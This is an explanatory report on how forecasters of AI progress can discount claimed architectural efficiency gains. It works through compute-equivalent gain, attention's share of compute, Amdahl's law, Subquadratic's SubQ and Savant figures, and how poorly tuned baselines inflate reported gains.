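# Discounting claimed architectural efficiency gains when forecasting AI progress

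## Architectures, training compute and how forecasts use efficiency gains

A neural network's architecture is the layout of the calculations that turn its input into its output. Researchers often publish a new architecture with a figure for the computation it saves, for example that it reaches the same quality with a third of the arithmetic. These figures matter to forecasters because many forecasts of AI progress are based on the amount of computation used to train the largest models. In such a forecast, a design that needs a third of the arithmetic has the same effect as three times as many chips. But researchers usually measure these savings on small models or work them out on paper. The savings are often smaller in the largest training runs, and occasionally larger. Discounting a claimed gain means estimating how much of it will remain at that size.

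### Language models, loss and FLOPs

Most of the architectures at issue are designs for language models. A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). Its output depends on its parameters, which are adjustable numbers; large models have hundreds of billions of them or more. Pretraining sets the parameters by running the network on an enormous body of text, comparing each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusting every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls this process training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and treats it as the source of the intelligence that later techniques harness.

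The loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. For one token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, and in training it is averaged over many tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 10%, the loss is −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here 10, which is the perplexity of choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

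Pachocki published the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed set of the company's own code, which the models had not seen in training. From these data Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. These small changes matter because the faster rate raises the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token by about 17% a year, compared with 2% before. Forecasters need to know whether the loss fell because the company used more computation or because it used computation better, and the loss data alone cannot settle this.

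A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication or addition. Training compute, C, is the total number of FLOPs used to train a model. A common approximation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters each token passes through and D is the number of training tokens. For example, training a model with a trillion such parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOPs.

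### Four designs

A language model needs a way to use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Before 2017 the usual choice was the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries a fixed-size list of numbers, its memory, from each step to the next. At each step it uses the new token and its own previous output to compute three "gates", which are sets of numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate multiplies the old memory, so a value near 0 erases an entry. The input gate scales the new information added to the memory, and the output gate controls how much of the memory reaches the prediction.

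The computation an LSTM needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but everything it retains must fit into a fixed-size memory. It is also slow to train because each step must wait for the previous one to finish, which leaves a chip built for thousands of simultaneous calculations partly unused.

The Transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, removes both restrictions. It keeps a separate vector (a list of numbers) for every token and connects each token to all earlier ones directly, through an operation known as full attention. From each token's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value, which are three further vectors. To update token i, it multiplies the query of i with the key of every token j up to and including i, which gives one score per pair. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values in proportion to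 the weights:

output_i = Σ_j w_ij · v_j, with w_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i·k_m / √d)

Here q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and both sums run over the tokens up to i. A feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, and the model repeats both operations through dozens of layers. During training the chips can handle all the tokens of a text at once. The drawback is that a text of n tokens requires n(n+1)/2 comparisons, which is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000. The feed-forward computation grows only in proportion to length, so the comparisons make up most of the total computation only when texts are long.

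Efficient attention refers to methods that need less computation than standard attention. Sliding-window attention compares each token only with the most recent tokens, perhaps a few thousand, and sparse attention compares it with a chosen subset. Linear attention replaces the exponential in the attention formula with a function that splits into one factor for the query and one for the key. The network can then combine the keys and values in a fixed-size running total and multiply each new query by that total instead of by every earlier key.

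State space models, which come from control engineering, also carry a fixed-size state h from token to token. They update it by a linear rule, h_t = P·h_(t−1) + Q·x_t, where x_t is the new token's vector and P and Q are matrices of learned numbers. Newer versions, of which Mamba is the best known, compute parts of these matrices afresh from each token, so that what the state keeps depends on the content of the text. Because the rule is linear, a chip can group the steps in any way and process a whole text in parallel, which the LSTM does not allow. Like the LSTM, however, these models may lose details from far back in the text because their state has a fixed size. Many developers therefore build hybrid models, which keep full attention in some layers and use a method that needs less computation in the rest.

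A mixture of experts (MoE) reduces computation in the feed-forward part of the model rather than in attention. It replaces the single feed-forward network in a layer with many parallel ones, called experts, and adds a small router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If 2 of 64 experts are active for each token, the layer has the parameters of 64 networks but does the arithmetic of two, plus a little for the router. An MoE model can use full or efficient attention, so one model can combine both savings.

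### How loss falls as compute grows

For a given design and training recipe, the loss falls along a regular curve, the scaling law:

L(C) = L_min + a·C^(−α)

L(C) is the loss after training with compute C. L_min is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The coefficient a sets the height of the curve. The scaling exponent α determines how fast the removable part shrinks as compute grows.

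Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, fitted this law to small Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters that they trained on web text. The fit gave L_min = 1.9, a = 86.2 and α = 0.093, which puts the loss at about 4.7 at 10^16 FLOPs and 4.2 at 10^17. Ten times the compute removes 19% of the removable loss, and halving the removable loss takes about 1,700 times the compute. The exponent varies between fits. Gundlach and colleagues cite an earlier one, on different data and with a different tokenizer, that gave 0.154. At that value, halving the removable loss takes 90 times the compute.

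### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

If more compute lowers the loss and a better method also lowers the loss, one can express the second in units of the first. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, named the resulting number the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). They devised it for improvements that developers add after pretraining, such as teaching a model to use a calculator, but the recipe works for architectures too:

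1. Train a model the old way with compute C and measure its performance.
2. Train a model the new way with the same C and measure its performance, p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old way would need to reach p*.
4. The CEG is C′/C.

If the old method would have needed five times the compute to match the new one's performance, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5. Davidson and colleagues require training to be optimal in both cases, because otherwise the gain includes the waste in a badly trained comparison model. They also note that the CEG is relative to a particular family of models, and that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark is a smaller overall improvement than five times the compute, since extra compute tends to improve performance on nearly everything.

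The scaling law shows how sensitive the measure is. Suppose two methods share L_min and α, and the new one has a lower coefficient a. Then

CEG = (a_old / a_new)^(1/α)

With α = 0.093, the exponent 1/α is almost 11. A new method that cuts the removable loss by 5% at equal compute has a CEG of 1.7, and one that cuts it by 10% has a CEG of 3.1. A reported gain of 3× therefore often reflects a cut of about 10% in removable loss. The same exponent magnifies an error of a few percent in either method's loss.

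In this simple case the gain is scale-invariant, meaning that it stays the same at every level of compute. Gundlach and colleagues define the CEG more generally as a function f(C): the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old one with compute C. If the exponents differ as well, and L_min is still the same, the algebra gives

f(C) = (a_old / a_new)^(1/α_new) · C^(1 − α_old/α_new)

If a new method has a larger exponent, its gain keeps growing with compute C, as the Transformer's does over the LSTM in their fits (the exponents are 0.093 and 0.067). A single number for such a gain means little without the compute at which it was measured.

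Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the CEG over some fixed reference method. A training run of 10^26 FLOPs that uses an architecture with a 3× gain has an effective compute of 3 × 10^26 FLOPs, because the reference method would have needed that many to reach the same loss. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes the gain as shifting the whole compute-versus-capability curve to the left, so a developer can train an equally capable model with less compute or a better model with the same compute.

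Ho notes that the compute savings from distillation do not carry over to frontier models. In distillation, developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which can cut the small model's training compute by a factor of thirty or more. But if nobody has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOPs, distillation does not make a new run of 10^25 FLOPs better than the best existing model. A forecaster of frontier capabilities therefore cannot multiply the frontier's compute by that factor.

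### The algorithmic term in a forecast

A forecast that counts only chips and money misses part of what makes models better. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10^5 to 10^6 times as much effective training compute as GPT-2, released about four years earlier, a figure that combines larger training runs with better methods. The best-known early forecast to include both is Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* report of 2020, which estimated how many FLOPs it would take to train an AI with roughly human abilities (AGI, artificial general intelligence) and when developers would have that many. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), later models, including Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, kept Cotra's method for estimating the FLOPs required.

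The supply side of such a forecast is a product of yearly growth factors. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) lists four: willingness to spend, FLOPs per dollar, the length of training runs, and algorithmic progress. With recent estimates, the first three multiply to 3.6× a year and algorithmic progress contributes another 3.0×, for a total of about 10.7× a year.

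Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write the same idea as Y = F(AC). Y is the length of tasks that an AI can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long they take people. C is training compute, A is the algorithmic multiplier, and F is an increasing function. Since A and C enter only as a product, doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. An error in A therefore distorts the forecast as much as an equal proportional error in C.

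The faster effective compute grows, the less such an error moves a predicted date. If effective compute grows by a factor r each year, a one-time gain of g brings every threshold forward by ln(g)/ln(r) years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020. Counting only this growth from hardware and spending, a 3× gain brings each threshold forward by about eight months.

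If a forecaster enters a claimed 10× gain and only 2× materialises, the predicted date moves 1.4 years earlier when it should have moved 0.4, an error of one year. If growth were 2× a year, the same mistake would make the date 2.3 years too early. Growth may well slow. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own projections of its computing budget, in which growth slackens around 2028, and projected that AI able to do month-long tasks at 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. In their model, the compute available for experiments limits how fast algorithms improve, so a slowdown in compute slows the growth of both A and C.

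A forecast with a yearly term for algorithmic progress already includes the usual flow of new methods, so adding a separate gain for a new architecture may count the same progress twice.

### Where a gain shrinks and where it grows

The claimed gain is the saving that a method's authors report. The realised gain is the saving under the conditions the forecast is about. For most forecasts, that means at frontier scale, which is the training compute of the largest models at a given date.

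Some of the difference can come from how the models were compared. If researchers tuned their own model but not the old one, part of the gain comes from the tuning. A test of one narrow skill can also overstate the gain from a design that is good at that skill but mediocre at predicting ordinary text.

Hardware is another cause. FLOPs measure only arithmetic, but laboratories pay for time on chips, which also depends on how fast data moves in and out of memory. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, which computes ordinary full attention in less time and with less energy but the same number of FLOPs. Conversely, a method that halves the FLOPs may save no time if chips handle its pattern of computation badly.

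Efficiency gains can also change with scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". But a gain can also turn out larger at scale than was first measured. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for MoE, in which the gain is 1.1× for a run of 10^20 FLOPs and 4× for one of 10^25. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, class a method as compute-dependent if it helps little or even does harm at a baseline level of compute but helps greatly above it. A researcher who tested such a method in a small experiment would drop it, and Gundlach and colleagues think that some may remain undiscovered for this reason.

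Caution does not always mean a bigger discount, and Cotra's report is a cautionary example. Cotra based its estimate of algorithmic progress on a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months, a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra judged that this rate would overstate progress on a harder and broader goal, because many researchers had been optimising directly for a narrow benchmark, and so assumed a factor of about 1.3 a year. On a logarithmic scale, that discount removed half of the measured gain.

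The reasoning was sensible, and Cotra said this was the least researched part of the model. But Epoch AI's later estimate for language models was 3.0 a year. The starting figure came from an image benchmark that was an easy target with little left to gain, so it was already too low before the discount lowered it further. The report's central date fell in the 2050s. When John Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version of the model, its forecast moved from 2043 to 2030. Other terms were also wrong in the same direction, but Astral Codex Ten concludes that correcting the algorithmic term alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations.

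## Working out what a claimed gain saves

Announcements of new architectures rarely give efficiency gains in the units that a forecast needs. In June 2026 Subquadratic, a start-up that builds language models for very long texts, presented a model called SubQ 1.1 Small. *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026) gives three efficiency figures. On a text of a million tokens, the model needs 64.5× less compute than full attention and runs 56× faster than FlashAttention-2. On 12 million tokens, it cuts attention compute by "nearly 1,000x". None of these figures is a compute-equivalent gain, so it would be a mistake to multiply effective compute by one of them without first working out what it saves. If effective compute grows 5× a year, multiplying it by 64.5 would bring every threshold forward by 2.6 years.

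### What the figure measures

The same invention can produce very different numbers, depending on which quantity its makers report:

- A growth rate describes how fast the cost rises with the size of the problem. "Linear instead of quadratic" is a claim of this kind. It leaves out the constants, so by itself it gives no saving at any particular size.
- A FLOP count gives the saving at a stated size, but often for one component of the model and not for all of it.
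- A running time depends on the chip and the software as well as on the number of operations.
- A price also depends on the seller's margin and on how large the model is.
- The loss at equal compute compares two methods by how well they train a model. Only this converts directly into a compute-equivalent gain.

The saving also depends on what the new method replaces. Subquadratic compares its model with full attention, but full attention in every layer was no longer the only sensible baseline in 2026. The Chinese lab DeepSeek already used sparse attention in its V3.2 and V4 models. LMSYS (2026), which develops software for running language models, describes another version in a Qwen model from Alibaba, which scans a compressed index about a quarter as long as the text and then reads only about 2,000 entries in full. If the trend in a forecast already includes methods like these, a new method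 adds only what it saves beyond them.

Most savings vary with model size and text length, and a laboratory handles texts of different lengths in pretraining, in reinforcement learning (further training in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score) and in serving users. In pretraining it can cut its text into pieces of a few thousand tokens, but a coding agent may have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens at once, both in reinforcement learning and when customers use it. So a method that saves compute only on long texts can save a lot in serving and almost nothing in pretraining. A forecast of what the largest training runs will produce needs the gain for pretraining and reinforcement learning, while a forecast of how many AI agents can run at once needs the gain for serving.

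### Crossover points

A method with a better growth rate often has a larger constant, in which case it loses on small problems and wins on large ones. The size at which the two methods cost the same is the crossover point. Suppose the old method takes n³ operations and the new one takes c·n^2.25. The new method is cheaper when

c·n^2.25 < n³, that is, when n > c^(4/3)

For c = 10^6, the crossover is at n = 10^8. A square matrix with 10^8 rows has 10^16 entries, ten thousand times the number of parameters in a trillion-parameter model. Past the crossover, the gain grows slowly. The new method reduces compute by a factor of only 1.7 at twice the crossover size, and a tenfold reduction needs a problem about 22 times the crossover size.

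These exponents come from matrix multiplication, which makes up nearly all the arithmetic in a neural network. A much faster method would therefore seem to reduce almost all of the compute used in training. The schoolbook method needs n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. As Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI released a proof on 24 November 2026 that the exponent is exactly 9/4. This means that the number of operations can grow as n^2.25, up to an arbitrarily small margin in the exponent, but no more slowly. If the constant factor were 1, this would cut the number of operations by a factor of 512 for matrices with 4,096 rows, a plausible size for a language model.

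The constant is far greater than a million. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm whose exponent can be made arbitrarily close to 9/4. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic", meaning that it is faster only at sizes that never arise in practice, and describes its hidden constants as "enormous". The paper gives no values for them, but the proof implies a rough lower limit. The algorithm repeatedly applies a fixed recipe for multiplying v × v blocks, which is useful only if it takes fewer than v³ multiplications. With the parameters in the proof, that requires v to exceed 10^18, even before the losses that the proof allows for.

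According to *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions* (2026), all the asymptotically fastest matrix multiplication algorithms since 1979 are approximate, and in general they either require unreasonable precision or have leading coefficients too large for practical use. Volker Strassen's 1969 method does help at ordinary sizes, though its exponent, about 2.81, is much worse. It splits each matrix into four blocks and multiplies them with seven block multiplications instead of eight, but needs 18 block additions. For n × n matrices, one such step takes 1.75n³ + 2.75n² additions and multiplications, against 2n³ − n² for the schoolbook method. The two counts are equal at n = 15, and at n = 4,096 one step saves about 12% of the operations.

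OpenAI's proof leaves room for better practical methods. It shows that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions at every size. For n = 4,096 that is about 67 million, compared with 69 billion for the schoolbook method, so a method could in principle need about 1,000 times fewer. But nobody has found a method that gets near this limit at such sizes, and Maier concludes that the result would not change practical computing, so a forecaster should enter it as a gain of 1×.

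### Attention's share of the compute

Efficient attention has far smaller constants, and its savings are real at lengths that people use. What limits it is that attention is only part of the model. The approximation C = 6ND from the previous section leaves out the comparisons between tokens, and the standard count for training adds them back:

FLOPs per token = 6N + 12 · layers · width · length

Width is the number of entries in each token's vector, and length is the number of tokens in the text. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition (2 FLOPs) when the model makes its prediction. Computing the adjustments takes about twice as much work, which brings the total to 6 FLOPs per parameter. For the comparisons, each layer multiplies one token's query with another token's key (2 · width FLOPs) and adds the other token's weighted value to the output (another 2 · width).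 That makes 4 · width FLOPs per pair of tokens, or 12 · width with the adjustments included.

In a plain Transformer, N is about 12 · layers · width². Each layer has four width × width matrices, for the queries, keys, values and output. It also has a feed-forward network with about 8 · width² parameters. Dividing the two terms gives a simple result:

attention / everything else = (12 · layers · width · length) / (72 · layers · width²) = length / (6 · width)

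For a model of width 4,096 trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, the ratio of attention FLOPs to all other FLOPs is one third, so attention takes a quarter of the total. Eliminating attention's FLOPs entirely would reduce training compute by a factor of 1.33. At a million tokens the ratio is about 41, and the same change would save a factor of about 40. The ratio doesn't depend on the number of layers, but at a fixed text length it falls as models get wider. Doubling the width halves the ratio, which limits the saving on 8,192-token texts to 1.17×.

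The formula is approximate. It counts comparisons between every pair of tokens in both directions, although a language model compares each token only with earlier ones. Software that skips the unneeded comparisons halves attention's arithmetic, which lowers the ceiling at 8,192 tokens to 1.17×. A mixture of experts raises attention's share, because it reduces the feed-forward arithmetic for a given width. The ratio also applies to serving, where the model only makes predictions, because both terms are smaller by the same factor of three.

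### Amdahl's law

The general rule for a saving on one part of a computation is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967. If a part accounts for a fraction p of the total cost and becomes s times cheaper, the whole becomes cheaper by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

With p = 0.25, as for attention at 8,192 tokens, a 2× saving on attention reduces the whole model's compute by a factor of 1.14. A 10× saving reduces it by 1.29, and a 64.5× saving by 1.33. Going from 10× to 64.5× therefore lowers the total by only about 3%.

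The law also applies within attention. Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues point out in *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report* that a hybrid model's compute still grows quadratically with context length, only with a smaller constant. Of the 48 layers in the Qwen model that LMSYS describes, 12 use attention and 36 carry a fixed-size state. If those 12 layers used full attention, the model could cut its attention FLOPs by at most 4×, however little compute the other 36 used. The Qwen developers also used sparse attention in the 12 layers.

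The same formula applies to a laboratory's whole compute budget. Suppose a fifth of all compute goes to long texts, and a new method cuts the compute for that fifth by 4×. The total falls by a factor of 1 / (0.8 + 0.05), or 1.18×. A forecaster may therefore have to apply the formula three times to convert a headline number into the quantity in a forecast, and the gain usually shrinks each time.

### The SubQ figures

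In Subquadratic's method, Subquadratic Sparse Attention (SSA), each token attends to a small selection of the other tokens, chosen by their content. Ramirez and colleagues withhold the mechanism, but we can infer a good deal about its compute use from their numbers. At 12 million tokens the model attends to 0.13% of token pairs, or about 16,000 tokens for each token. The 64.5× reduction at a million tokens also works out to about 16,000. So each token attends to a roughly constant number of others however long the text is, and the method's saving over full attention is a factor of about the text length divided by 16,000.

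That puts the crossover near 16,000 tokens, which is also where the company measured equal speed on a single attention layer. The three headline figures describe one property. The 64.5× and the "nearly 1,000x" are the same FLOP saving at two text lengths, and the 56× is the running-time speedup that corresponds to the 64.5×. The "nearly 1,000x" is also generous, since reading 0.13% of the pairs is a reduction of about 770×.

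All these figures are for attention alone. The announcement says that SubQ 1.1 Small "requires 64.5x less compute than dense attention", and mentions only further down the page that the speed test covered a single attention layer. The next table applies the formulas above to Ramirez and colleagues' FLOP counts, for a model with a width of 4,096.

| Text length (tokens) | Attention's share of FLOPs | Saving if attention were free | Reported saving on attention | Saving on the whole model |
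|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 25% | 1.33× | none (below the crossover) | none |
| 32,768 | 57% | 2.3× | 2.1× | 1.4× |
| 131,072 | 84% | 6.3× | 8.0× | 3.8× |
| 524,288 | 96% | 22× | 31.5× | 13× |
| 1 million | 98% | 42× | 64.5× | 26× |

The saving on the whole model is still large at a million tokens, though well under half the headline figure, and there is none at a few thousand tokens. Ramirez and colleagues call their setting extremely conservative and report good results from limited experiments with four times the sparsity. That would lower the crossover to about 4,000 tokens, but no setting can raise the 1.33× ceiling at 8,192 tokens.

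The choice of baseline changes the result about as much as the text length does. Ramirez and colleagues also compare SSA with the sparse attention in DeepSeek's V3.2. In V3.2, a small scoring network called the indexer compares every token with all the others and picks 2,048 for the main attention to process. The indexer's compute grows quadratically with text length, and beyond about 52,000 tokens it exceeds that of the main attention. SSA's reported advantage over this design is 17.1× at a million tokens and 3.2× at 128,000.

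Even these figures look too high. The 568 trillion FLOPs listed for an SSA layer at a million tokens equals the figure for DeepSeek's main attention without the indexer, so it includes no compute for choosing which tokens to read. It is also based on each token reading 2,048 others, whereas the tested SubQ model read about 16,000. If compute is proportional to the number of tokens read, SSA at the tested setting would need about 4.5 quadrillion FLOPs per layer at a million tokens, against 9.7 quadrillion for DeepSeek's design, a gain of about 2×. At 128,000 tokens, SSA would need about 2.5 times as many FLOPs as DeepSeek's method. With four times the sparsity, the gain at a million tokens would be about 8.5×, if quality held up.

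### What outsiders tested

Subquadratic engaged Appen, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, to check its results. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, June 2026) reports two tests. The first hid a single fact in a long text and asked the model to return it, with 50 samples at each length. The model succeeded every time at 1 and 2 million tokens. It succeeded in 49 of 50 samples at both 6 and 12 million tokens, but Appen ran those lengths on a smaller "nano" variant, which Subquadratic's announcement does not mention. The second test used 1,055 competitive programming problems, and the model solved 89.7% of them in at least one of four attempts.

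The June evaluation's published results cover quality but not speed or cost. Those measurements came from Appen's May test of the previous release. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026), in *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel*, timed the attention step on an Nvidia B200 chip at a million tokens. SSA took 381 milliseconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4 seconds, 56 times as long. They counted 62.8× fewer FLOPs for SSA, close to the company's own ratio. But for full attention at this length, Appen reports 9.1 quadrillion FLOPs and Subquadratic reports 252 quadrillion, both supposedly for one layer. The larger count is about 28 times the smaller, so it may be the total for a 28-layer model. The ratio is unaffected, but the absolute counts shouldn't be used in a cost estimate until this discrepancy is resolved.

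The May test also measured quality and found the usual weakness in retrieval over long texts. On 128,000-token texts, the model found single facts every time but scored 68% on the hardest multiple-key test.

Neither evaluation timed the whole model or compared it with another kind of sparse attention. Neither measured the loss at equal compute, which is the most important omission for a forecast because a compute-equivalent gain can't be calculated without it. Subquadratic could not easily have calculated one, because it did not train SubQ from scratch. It replaced the attention in an existing open-weight model and continued pretraining on roughly a trillion tokens of long documents and code. Most of the model's knowledge came from the earlier training, which somebody else had done with the original attention. Ramirez and colleagues also found that continued pretraining on long texts could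 displace some of that knowledge. In earlier versions, retrieval improved while scores on knowledge tests fell, so they added further training to recover what was lost. A fair comparison would also have to count the compute used for that further training.

### The Savant release

On 2 December 2026 Subquadratic released a larger-scale product, Savant, with a context window of 4 million tokens, which it plans to extend to 12 million. A chart on the product page, *SubQ Savant*, gives the saving on attention as 23× at 128,000 tokens, 114× at a million and 575× at 4 million, all higher than the June figures at the same lengths. The 575× saving implies that each token now attends to about 7,300 others, less than half as many as before.

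Savant's maker advertises it as 20 times cheaper than Anthropic's Sonnet. For a mix of 70% cached input, 20% new input and 10% output, the listed prices work out at about $0.08 per million tokens for Savant and $1.47 for Sonnet 5.5. But Sonnet scores higher on several of the page's benchmarks, including software engineering and scientific reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna is a closer match, scoring 84.2 to Savant's 84.5 on reasoning over multiple documents and 66.6 to Savant's 66.4 on software engineering. Luna costs about $0.13 for the same mix, so Savant's price advantage over the most similar model is about 1.7×, far below 575×. This is weak evidence about the cost of computation, because prices reflect margins and model sizes as well as architecture, and a start-up may sell below cost to win customers.

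The saving also depends on how much text customers send. Subquadratic's chief executive, Alex Whedon, said in an interview for Dotson's *Subquadratic releases Savant AI model* (2026) that its enterprise customers typically limit themselves to 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, even with models that accept a million. At 128,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, the chart's 23× gain on attention becomes about 5× on the whole model, measured against full attention. Whedon hopes customers will send longer texts once these are affordable. If they do, the saving per token will grow, but so will the number of tokens they pay for.

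### Which forecast quantities the figures affect

The figures are most relevant to the cost of serving long texts. A forecast of how many agents can work on large codebases, or what they will cost, could reasonably assume a 4× to 5× saving at 128,000 tokens compared with a model that uses full attention in every layer. Compared with a competing model that already uses sparse attention, 1× to 2× is a better guess until someone tests the two side by side.

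Reinforcement learning is an intermediate case. When an agent works through a task that grows to 200,000 tokens, the context averages about 100,000 tokens during generation. At that length and a width of 4,096, attention takes about 80% of the FLOPs for each new token, and generation would take about a third as many FLOPs with SSA at its June setting as with full attention. The share of a laboratory's training budget affected depends on how much of its reinforcement learning uses such long tasks, which laboratories seldom publish.

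Long-text training is harder to classify. Ramirez and colleagues write that SSA let them run more than a hundred experiments at lengths where most teams could afford only a handful. At a million tokens, the saving on each run was probably well over 10×. But almost nobody would have paid for a hundred such runs with full attention, so it makes little sense to count the saving as extra compute. The method adds the ability to handle very long texts, and perhaps speeds up research in that area. A forecaster who cares about tasks that need millions of tokens should treat it as a change in which tasks are possible.

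Most compute forecasts multiply pretraining compute, and for pretraining the published evidence supports a gain of 1×, which is no saving. For texts of 8,192 tokens, the gain can be at most 1.33× at a model width of 4,096, and less for wider models. If effective compute grows 5× a year, reaching that ceiling would bring a threshold forward by about two months, compared with 2.6 years for the headline gain of 64.5×.

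## Checking the gain against a well-tuned baseline

Many developers of new methods report the loss at equal compute, which is the comparison needed to calculate a compute-equivalent gain. But the gain is real only if they trained the old method as well as they could. When other researchers repeat these comparisons more carefully, the gain usually shrinks and often disappears.

### Why gains shrink on a second test

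Before a training run starts, researchers have to choose dozens of settings, or hyperparameters. The most important is the learning rate, which determines how far the parameters move at each step. The best values differ between models, and the only reliable way to find them is to train with many different settings and compare the results. Researchers have a strong reason to do this for their own method, but they often copy the old method's settings from an earlier paper.

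A poorly tuned baseline can account for an entire published gain. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined the settings OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020, which several later papers reused for their baselines. For a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate made the baseline up to 2× faster to train. A new method could therefore train up to 2× faster than the untuned baseline without beating the tuned one.

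Comparing models at the wrong moment has a similar effect. Researchers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and a model performs best only once the rate has come all the way down. Suppose a new method finishes its planned steps in 12 hours and the baseline needs 24. A comparison at hour 12 would catch the baseline halfway through its schedule, with a worse loss than it would have reached in a run planned for 12 hours. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, found this mistake in several of the papers they re-tested.

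Chance can also produce an apparent gain, because two runs with the same settings but different random seeds (which determine the starting parameters, among other things) end with slightly different scores. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model with three seeds and measured its average accuracy on twelve standard tests. The scores were 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. This variation sets the noise floor, and a gain below it is not evidence of an improvement. One run per method is not enough to estimate this floor.

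The noise looks small as a difference in loss but is larger when converted to compute. Zhao and colleagues also trained the baseline on a second type of chip, with the same code and data, and the two losses differed by 0.015 on a loss of about 2.49. If the part of the loss that no training can remove is 1.9, as in the fit by Gundlach and colleagues on other data, this difference is 2.5% of the removable loss. At the two scaling exponents given earlier, 0.093 and 0.154, it corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2× to 1.3× from changing only the chip.

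Researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that seem to work, which turns noise into a steady bias. If a laboratory tries 19 useless modifications and accepts any result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, it has a 62% chance of accepting at least one (1 − 0.95^19). On average, the best of the 19 will score about 1.8 standard deviations above the baseline. Nobody knows how many failed attempts precede a typical paper, but it doesn't take many to create this bias.

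Finally, a gain may depend on the software used to measure it. SOAP is an optimiser, the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments to its parameters, and its developers reported that it beat the usual optimiser, AdamW. They used a popular codebase that by default lowers the learning rate only to 10% of its peak, applies very little weight decay (a constant pull of the parameters towards zero) and adds an extra term to the loss. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) lowered the learning rate to 1% of its peak, raised the weight decay to a more typical value and dropped the extra term, and found that AdamW beat SOAP.

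### Fifty modifications in one codebase

A gain transfers if it reappears in another codebase, task, model size or training recipe. Narang, Chung and colleagues at Google ran the best-known early test of transfer in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021). They reimplemented about 50 variants of the Transformer in one codebase, with a baseline of 223 million parameters, the size of T5-base. They pretrained each variant on about 34 billion tokens, keeping the hyperparameters fixed and either the parameter count or the FLOPs roughly equal. They then fine-tuned the models (trained them further on a specific task) for language understanding, summarisation and question answering, and separately trained each design to translate English into German.

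Most variants did not help. Narang and colleagues don't count the ones that did, but Zhao and colleagues put the number at about five meaningful improvements out of more than 40 modifications. In the full table of results, 15 of 51 variants finished pretraining with a lower loss than the baseline. Five of those were ahead by 0.011 or less, and another five were near-copies of the gated feed-forward network.

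Many of the successes were small changes, such as gated networks and RMSNorm, a simpler way of rescaling vectors between operations. Others added parameters or ran more slowly. Mixture of experts also succeeded, reaching a loss of 1.785 against the baseline's 1.838 with about 5% more FLOPs. Several of the successes, including mixture of experts, came from people who had developed them in the same codebase that Narang and colleagues used. We would expect this if gains depend on software details that papers don't describe.

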